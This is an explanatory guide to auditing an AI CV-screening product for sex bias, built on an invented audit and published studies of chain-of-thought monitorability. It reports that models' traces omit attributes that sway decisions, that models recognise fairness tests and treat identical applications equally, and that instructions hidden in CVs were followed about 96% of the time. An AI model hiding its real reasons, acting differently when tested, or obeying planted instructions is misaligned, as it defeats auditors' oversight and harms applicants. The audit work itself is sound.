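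In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their traces contained. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, in another OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models do more without writing out their reasoning when the base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its trace.

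Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, but the two papers measured different things. Guan and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect particular behaviour in the models of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues measured two abilities that could make detection harder, which they call imperfect proxies. A model that can reason silently may still write most of its reasoning down.

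Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for traces that carry more information about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful. It also made traces more consistent with outputs, but that does not show that the traces are faithful, since a well-written rationalisation is also consistent with the output.

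Outsiders often can't tell which of these effects a new model will show. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to share their evidence on how architecture and training methods affect monitorability. Until they do, the CV provider should measure the mention rate, the length of the traces and the number of empty traces after every upgrade. Screening a CV is easier than many of the problems models can now solve without writing out their reasoning, so future traces may contain little about how the model reached its recommendation.

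## Weighing the evidence and writing the finding: a worked audit

The auditor of the CV model now has to decide what the provider's exhibits prove. All the figures for this audit are invented. The product runs on a hosted model that returns only summaries of its reasoning. The event log lists 40,000 recommendations. Because the provider chose the 500 traces it submitted, the auditor draws another 500 at random from the log. None of these mentions sex either.

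### How much 500 traces can prove

Suppose sex sways a share *s* of the recommendations, and the traces mention it in a share *m* of those cases. The chance that *n* random traces contain no mention is

$$(1-sm)^n$$

If sex sways 5% of cases and the mention rate is 25%, the chance of finding no mention in 500 traces is (1 − 0.0125)<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.002. Finding none therefore looks like strong evidence that sex sways far fewer than 5% of cases, but only if the mention rate is at least 25%.

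The formula also gives an upper limit on *s*, the share of cases that sex sways. If none of 500 traces mentions sex, then *sm* is at most about 0.6% with 95% confidence, so *s* is at most about 0.6% divided by *m*.

| Mention rate | Chance of no mentions in 500 traces, if sex sways 5% of cases | Most that sex could sway, after 500 traces without a mention | The same, after 5,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
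| 25% | 0.002 | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.78 | 60% | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

Collecting more traces therefore helps only if the auditor knows that the mention rate is above some minimum.

### Measuring the mention rate

To measure the rate, the auditor adds a date of birth, which, like sex, is a personal detail that a model might use without mentioning it. The auditor runs each of 1,500 CVs ten times without a date of birth and ten times with one in 1964. For 60 CVs, the model invites the candidate at least nine times without the date and rejects the candidate at least nine times with it. The auditor reads the trace from one such rejection for each of the 60 CVs, and none gives age as a reason.

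The true rate could still be a little above zero. The upper limit is the rate at which 60 traces would contain no mention only 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^{60}=0.05,\qquad m=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

A quick approximation for any such test is 3 divided by the number of cases.

The provider needs a lower limit, though, and this result doesn't give one. If age had appeared as a reason in the traces for 54 of the 60 cases, the auditor could have been 95% confident that the rate was at least 80%. The absence of age from 500 ordinary traces would then have been good evidence that age swayed less than about 1% of cases.

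A high rate for age might not apply to sex, because rates can differ widely between attributes within one model and task. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found that Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where changing an applicant's religion flipped a loan decision. The figure for ethnicity was 1.7%.

### Swapping the details that indicate sex

A paired test directly measures the effect of sex on the recommendation. The auditor draws 1,000 CVs from the log, makes a male and a female version of each by changing the first name, title and pronouns, and runs each version once with the settings customers use.

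| | Female version invited | Female version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Male version invited | 412 | 24 |
| Male version rejected | 7 | 557 |

The recommendation changes for 31 CVs, 24 times against the woman and 7 times against the man. The other 969 pairs give no information about which sex the model favours, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, explain for their own paired tests. If sex made no difference, each of the 31 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 7 is

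$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{31}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{31}\approx 0.003$$

The sum is the chance of seven or fewer heads in 31 tosses, and doubling it adds the chance of an equally uneven split against men. The auditor should always allow for both directions, because models can favour either sex. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 newer models, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

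The CV model's gap is 24 minus 7, or 17 in 1,000. That is 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.8. If half of the 40,000 recommendations concerned women, about 340 more women would have been invited under a man's name.

#### Changes that happen by chance

The total of 31 changes is not in itself evidence of bias, because a language model can change its answer even when the CV stays the same. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 unaltered CVs seven times each, and 1.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's labels and 5.6% of GPT-6 Luna's differed from the usual label for that CV. At GPT-6.1 Sol's rate, two runs of the same 1,000 CVs would disagree on roughly 17 to 33 of them, so chance alone could produce 31 changes, though it would rarely split them 24 to 7.

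Noise can also hide a real effect. If the CV model were less stable and 81 recommendations had changed, the same 1.7-point gap would mean a split of 49 to 32, with a *p* of about 0.08. The auditor would need more CVs, or several runs of each version. Reruns are especially important if the product creates a shortlist. In Ul Haq and colleagues' study, adding demographic details to a CV pushed 4% to 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top-five candidates off the list, but just running the model again replaced 18%.

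The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent. If the auditor had made them from 50 CVs with 20 different names each, one unusual CV could account for many of the changes. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement, so they checked their results by treating each advertisement as a single unit.

#### The mention rate for sex itself

The changed decisions also let the auditor check whether the traces cite sex when it affects a decision. The auditor reads both traces for each of the 31 CVs, and none gives sex as a reason. Some of the 31 changes are probably noise, so the auditor can't put a precise limit on how often the traces cite sex when it matters. If sex caused only the surplus of 17, finding no mentions would limit that rate to about 16%. The paired test found an effect that the traces gave no sign of, so the absence of sex from other traces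 is not reassuring.

### If the test had found no difference

If none of the 1,000 recommendations had changed, the auditor could have concluded with 95% confidence that these swaps change fewer than 0.3% of recommendations. But a result of zero changes would have been surprising from a model as variable as GPT-6.1 Sol, and the auditor would have needed to check that the software hadn't returned saved answers.

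A more likely reassuring result is an almost even split, such as 13 to 9. The *p* would be about 0.5, but the gap could still be as large as 1.3 points against women. "We found no significant difference" would therefore be true of a model that might treat hundreds of women unfairly. Before the test, the auditor should work out the smallest gap it would detect four times out of five:

$$\text{detectable gap}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

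Here *d* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes and *n* is the number of pairs. If 3.1% of decisions change, a test with 1,000 pairs can detect a gap of about 1.6 points. Detecting a gap of half a point would take about 9,700 pairs.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show what a convincing negative result requires. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons of demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. They also set a margin in advance, equal to the largest ranking penalty in an earlier study, and collected more data until they could rule out a hiring penalty of that size. They couldn't do so for lending or triage. To test their method, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. It measured a large disparity of 0.50 as 0.48,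 but could not reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero.

The CV auditor can do the same by agreeing a margin of, say, one point with the provider and testing a deliberately biased copy of the product. The margin describes the precision of the test, and discrimination smaller than the margin can still be unlawful.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models almost always recognised a fairness test when they saw four identical applications under different names, and ranked all four equally. The auditor should therefore submit the two versions of a CV separately, as ordinary applications.

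### Proxies and group outcomes

Changing the name, title and pronouns leaves every other sign of sex in place. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested what remains when an employer removes names. The study used 100 invented CVs without names and added languages, activities, voluntary work and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore, such as a robotics club or baking. All the models tested for this identified the candidate's gender from such details, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Across 18 models, the results favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

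Most newer models in Gao and colleagues' study favoured women's names, so a model might favour both women's names and men's hobbies. Nobody has shown this in a single model, because the two studies used different CVs and mostly different models. But the possibility is a good reason to test names and hobbies separately as well as together, since opposite effects could cancel out.

The auditor should also keep the CV model's reasoning switched on if customers do, because reasoning could increase or reduce any disparities. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale increased the disparities in some models, whereas *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports smaller effects with written reasoning than earlier researchers found without it.

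Swapping details cannot show how women and men fare overall. Suppose the log records that the product invited 18% of women and 23% of men. The swapped details explain perhaps 1.7 points of that five-point gap. The rest might come from qualifications, the jobs people applied for, or a penalty for career breaks, which the auditor can test separately. The applicable law determines whether the remaining gap is lawful.

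A rejected candidate may want to know about one decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an applicant whose score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 when the auditing method neutralised the signs of sex, age and race together. An accompanying explanation attributed 9.8 points to the sign of sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. Those add up to only 21.5 points of the 38.2-point increase, so the change in the score is firmer evidence than how the explanation divided it among causes.

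### How the design compares with a published audit

The closest published counterpart is an audit of language-model hiring systems from November 2026, by Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*

| | The invented audit | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | One product, as customers use it | Four open-weight models in an experimental screening system |
| CVs | 1,000 from real candidates | 14 synthetic ones, each in 15 versions with different qualifications |
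| Runs | One per version | 20 per version in the tests of qualifications |
| Output | Invite or reject | Six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores and rankings |
| Names | One man's and one woman's per CV | 80 Indian names per CV, and 400 first names in a parallel American study |

Roy and colleagues checked whether each model responded to changes that ought to matter, and the CV auditor should do the same. When they removed three required qualifications, scores out of 100 fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive. Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate fell in only two of the 14 jobs. A measure that barely changes when three required qualifications are missing could easily miss the effect of a name. If the CV product calculates a score before it decides, the auditor should therefore compare the scores too.

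In their introduction, Roy and colleagues report little or no bias in any of the models, and the Indian surnames made no significant difference on average. But their appendix lists 29 significant differences between groups of American first names, all from Nemotron-3-Ultra. For the same surgeon's CV, that model's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. Roy and colleagues also warn that a lack of significant results doesn't make a model neutral. An auditor should therefore report each model separately and not rely on a provider's summary of this study.

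The order of the candidates affected the results more than their names did. Two of the four models chose the stronger of two CVs less than half the time when it came first. But Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the candidate listed first, so auditors can't assume which position helps. The CV model processes one candidate at a time, but an auditor of a product that compares candidates would have to run every comparison in both orders.

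Roy and colleagues also hid instructions in CVs. The best protection reduced the rate at which the models followed them from about 96% to below 6%. A planted recruiter's note might therefore have no effect on a well-protected product, which is another reason to use an ordinary detail, such as a date of birth, as the cue.

In all 93 cases where their manipulation reversed a decision, the model's stated justification contained a new inconsistency, such as a missing qualification listed as present. Comparing the stated reasons with the CV can expose that kind of interference, but it may not expose the influence of a candidate's name.

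### Cost, and causes nobody thought to test

Providers may object that direct tests take more work than reading explanations. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that matched CVs are the best evidence of discrimination, but that writing dozens for each type of job after every retraining is too slow for modern software releases. It therefore proposes generating them automatically.

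Running the model is cheap. Ul Haq and colleagues paid $9.65 per 1,000 calls to GPT-6.1 Sol, so running 1,000 pairs once would cost about $19, and running them five times would cost less than $100. Most of the expense is checking that each edit changes only what it should. *Biases in the Blind Spot* discarded 42% of its proposed tests, mainly because the edits changed something else as well. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to check their edits. The provider can reuse the CVs for the next version of the model.

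A stronger objection is that a paired test finds only the causes somebody thought to test. An auditor who swaps only names won't discover that part-time work lowers a candidate's score. An attribution chart with a long negative bar for "part-time" would suggest it, and so would traces that repeatedly mention "limited availability".

The auditor should use explanations to get ideas for tests. An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for this, and a wrong one leads to only one unnecessary test.

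But the auditor shouldn't take ideas only from explanations, because any factor they leave out would then go untested. *Biases in the Blind Spot* had a language model propose possible causes after reading only a sample of the applications, without seeing any decisions or explanations. It found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish. This method can still miss causes that the language model doesn't propose, so the auditor should combine its suggestions with those from the chart, the traces and people who know the law and the industry.

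Testing many causes raises the risk of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The result for names, at 0.003, would be significant with ten tests (threshold 0.005) but not with 20 (0.0025). The auditor should therefore name the main test in advance, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and check any surprising result from the other tests on new CVs.

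### The licensing statement

Li and colleagues propose a format for findings of this kind, called the licensing statement. "Licensing" here means that the evidence justifies a conclusion, not legal permission. The auditor states the claim, its scope, the evidence and its access tier, and the comparison used to judge each result. The auditor then marks every link between the evidence and the conclusion as supported, unsupported or assumed.

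- If all the necessary links are supported, the conclusion is licensed.
- If any necessary link is unsupported, the conclusion is not licensed.
- If at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should explain how to test the assumption.

"Unsupported" covers inconclusive tests as well as failed ones, so it doesn't mean that the claim is false.

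Li and colleagues designed the format for oversight of reasoning traces, but auditors can easily adapt it to the other exhibits. In the CV case, the claim is that a candidate's sex does not affect the recommendation, and the scope is version 3.4 of the product with its standard settings.

| Exhibit | Link from the product to the exhibit | Link from the exhibit to the claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
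| Attention map (Tier I data from another model) | Unsupported: the provider used an open-weight stand-in | Assumed: a biased copy could show whether such a map reveals bias | Not licensed for any claim about the product |
| Attribution chart (calculated from inputs and outputs) | Supported: the auditor recalculated it on version 3.4 | Unsupported: the method missed a bias against women's colleges that the auditor had created on purpose | Not licensed as evidence about sex; useful for choosing tests |
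| 500 reasoning traces (Tier III summaries) | Supported: the log shows that they come from the original decisions | Unsupported: no trace mentioned age in 60 influenced cases, or gave sex as a reason in the 31 changed pairs | Not licensed as evidence about sex |
| The auditor's paired test (recommendations) | Supported: the auditor ran it on version 3.4 | Supported for first names, titles and pronouns | Licensed: these details affect recommendations, so the claim is false |

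The evidence would support a conclusion about other employers only if their applicants resemble those in the sample. The auditor could test this by repeating the swaps on those applicants' CVs.

### Model wording

A finding should state what the auditor accepts, for what purpose, on what evidence and with what limits. Suppose the provider changes the model and the auditor tests 3,000 new pairs. If the results are good, the auditor could accept them in these words:

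> We accept the retest as evidence that first names, titles and pronouns do not change the invitation rate by one percentage point or more. In 3,000 pairs of CVs, version 3.5 invited the male versions 0.1 points more often (95% confidence interval: 0.4 points less often to 0.6 points more often). We agreed the one-point margin before the test. The same method detected a bias we had created on purpose. This finding does not cover other signs of sex or later versions.

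The reasoning traces deserve acceptance for a limited purpose, because the auditor has also checked 200 of their factual statements:

> We accept the reasoning summaries to help check facts about a candidate. In a random sample of 200 factual statements, 194 matched the CV. We do not accept the summaries as the reasons for a recommendation, or as evidence that sex had no effect. In 60 test cases, a date of birth changed the recommendation, but no summary gave age as a reason.

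The provider's original claim fails:

> We reject the claim that a candidate's sex does not affect the recommendation. We changed only the first name, title and pronouns in 1,000 CVs. The recommendation changed in 31 cases, 24 times against the woman and 7 times against the man (exact two-sided *p* = 0.003). The 500 reasoning summaries do not outweigh this result, because we have no evidence that they mention sex when it affects the recommendation.

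Rejecting an exhibit needs different wording from rejecting a claim:

> We give the attention map no weight because the provider made it with a model that the product does not use. This conclusion is not evidence for or against discrimination.

When the auditor accepts a piece of evidence, the same paragraph should state the limits of that acceptance. This makes it harder for a provider to quote "We accept the reasoning summaries" in a brochure and leave out those limits.
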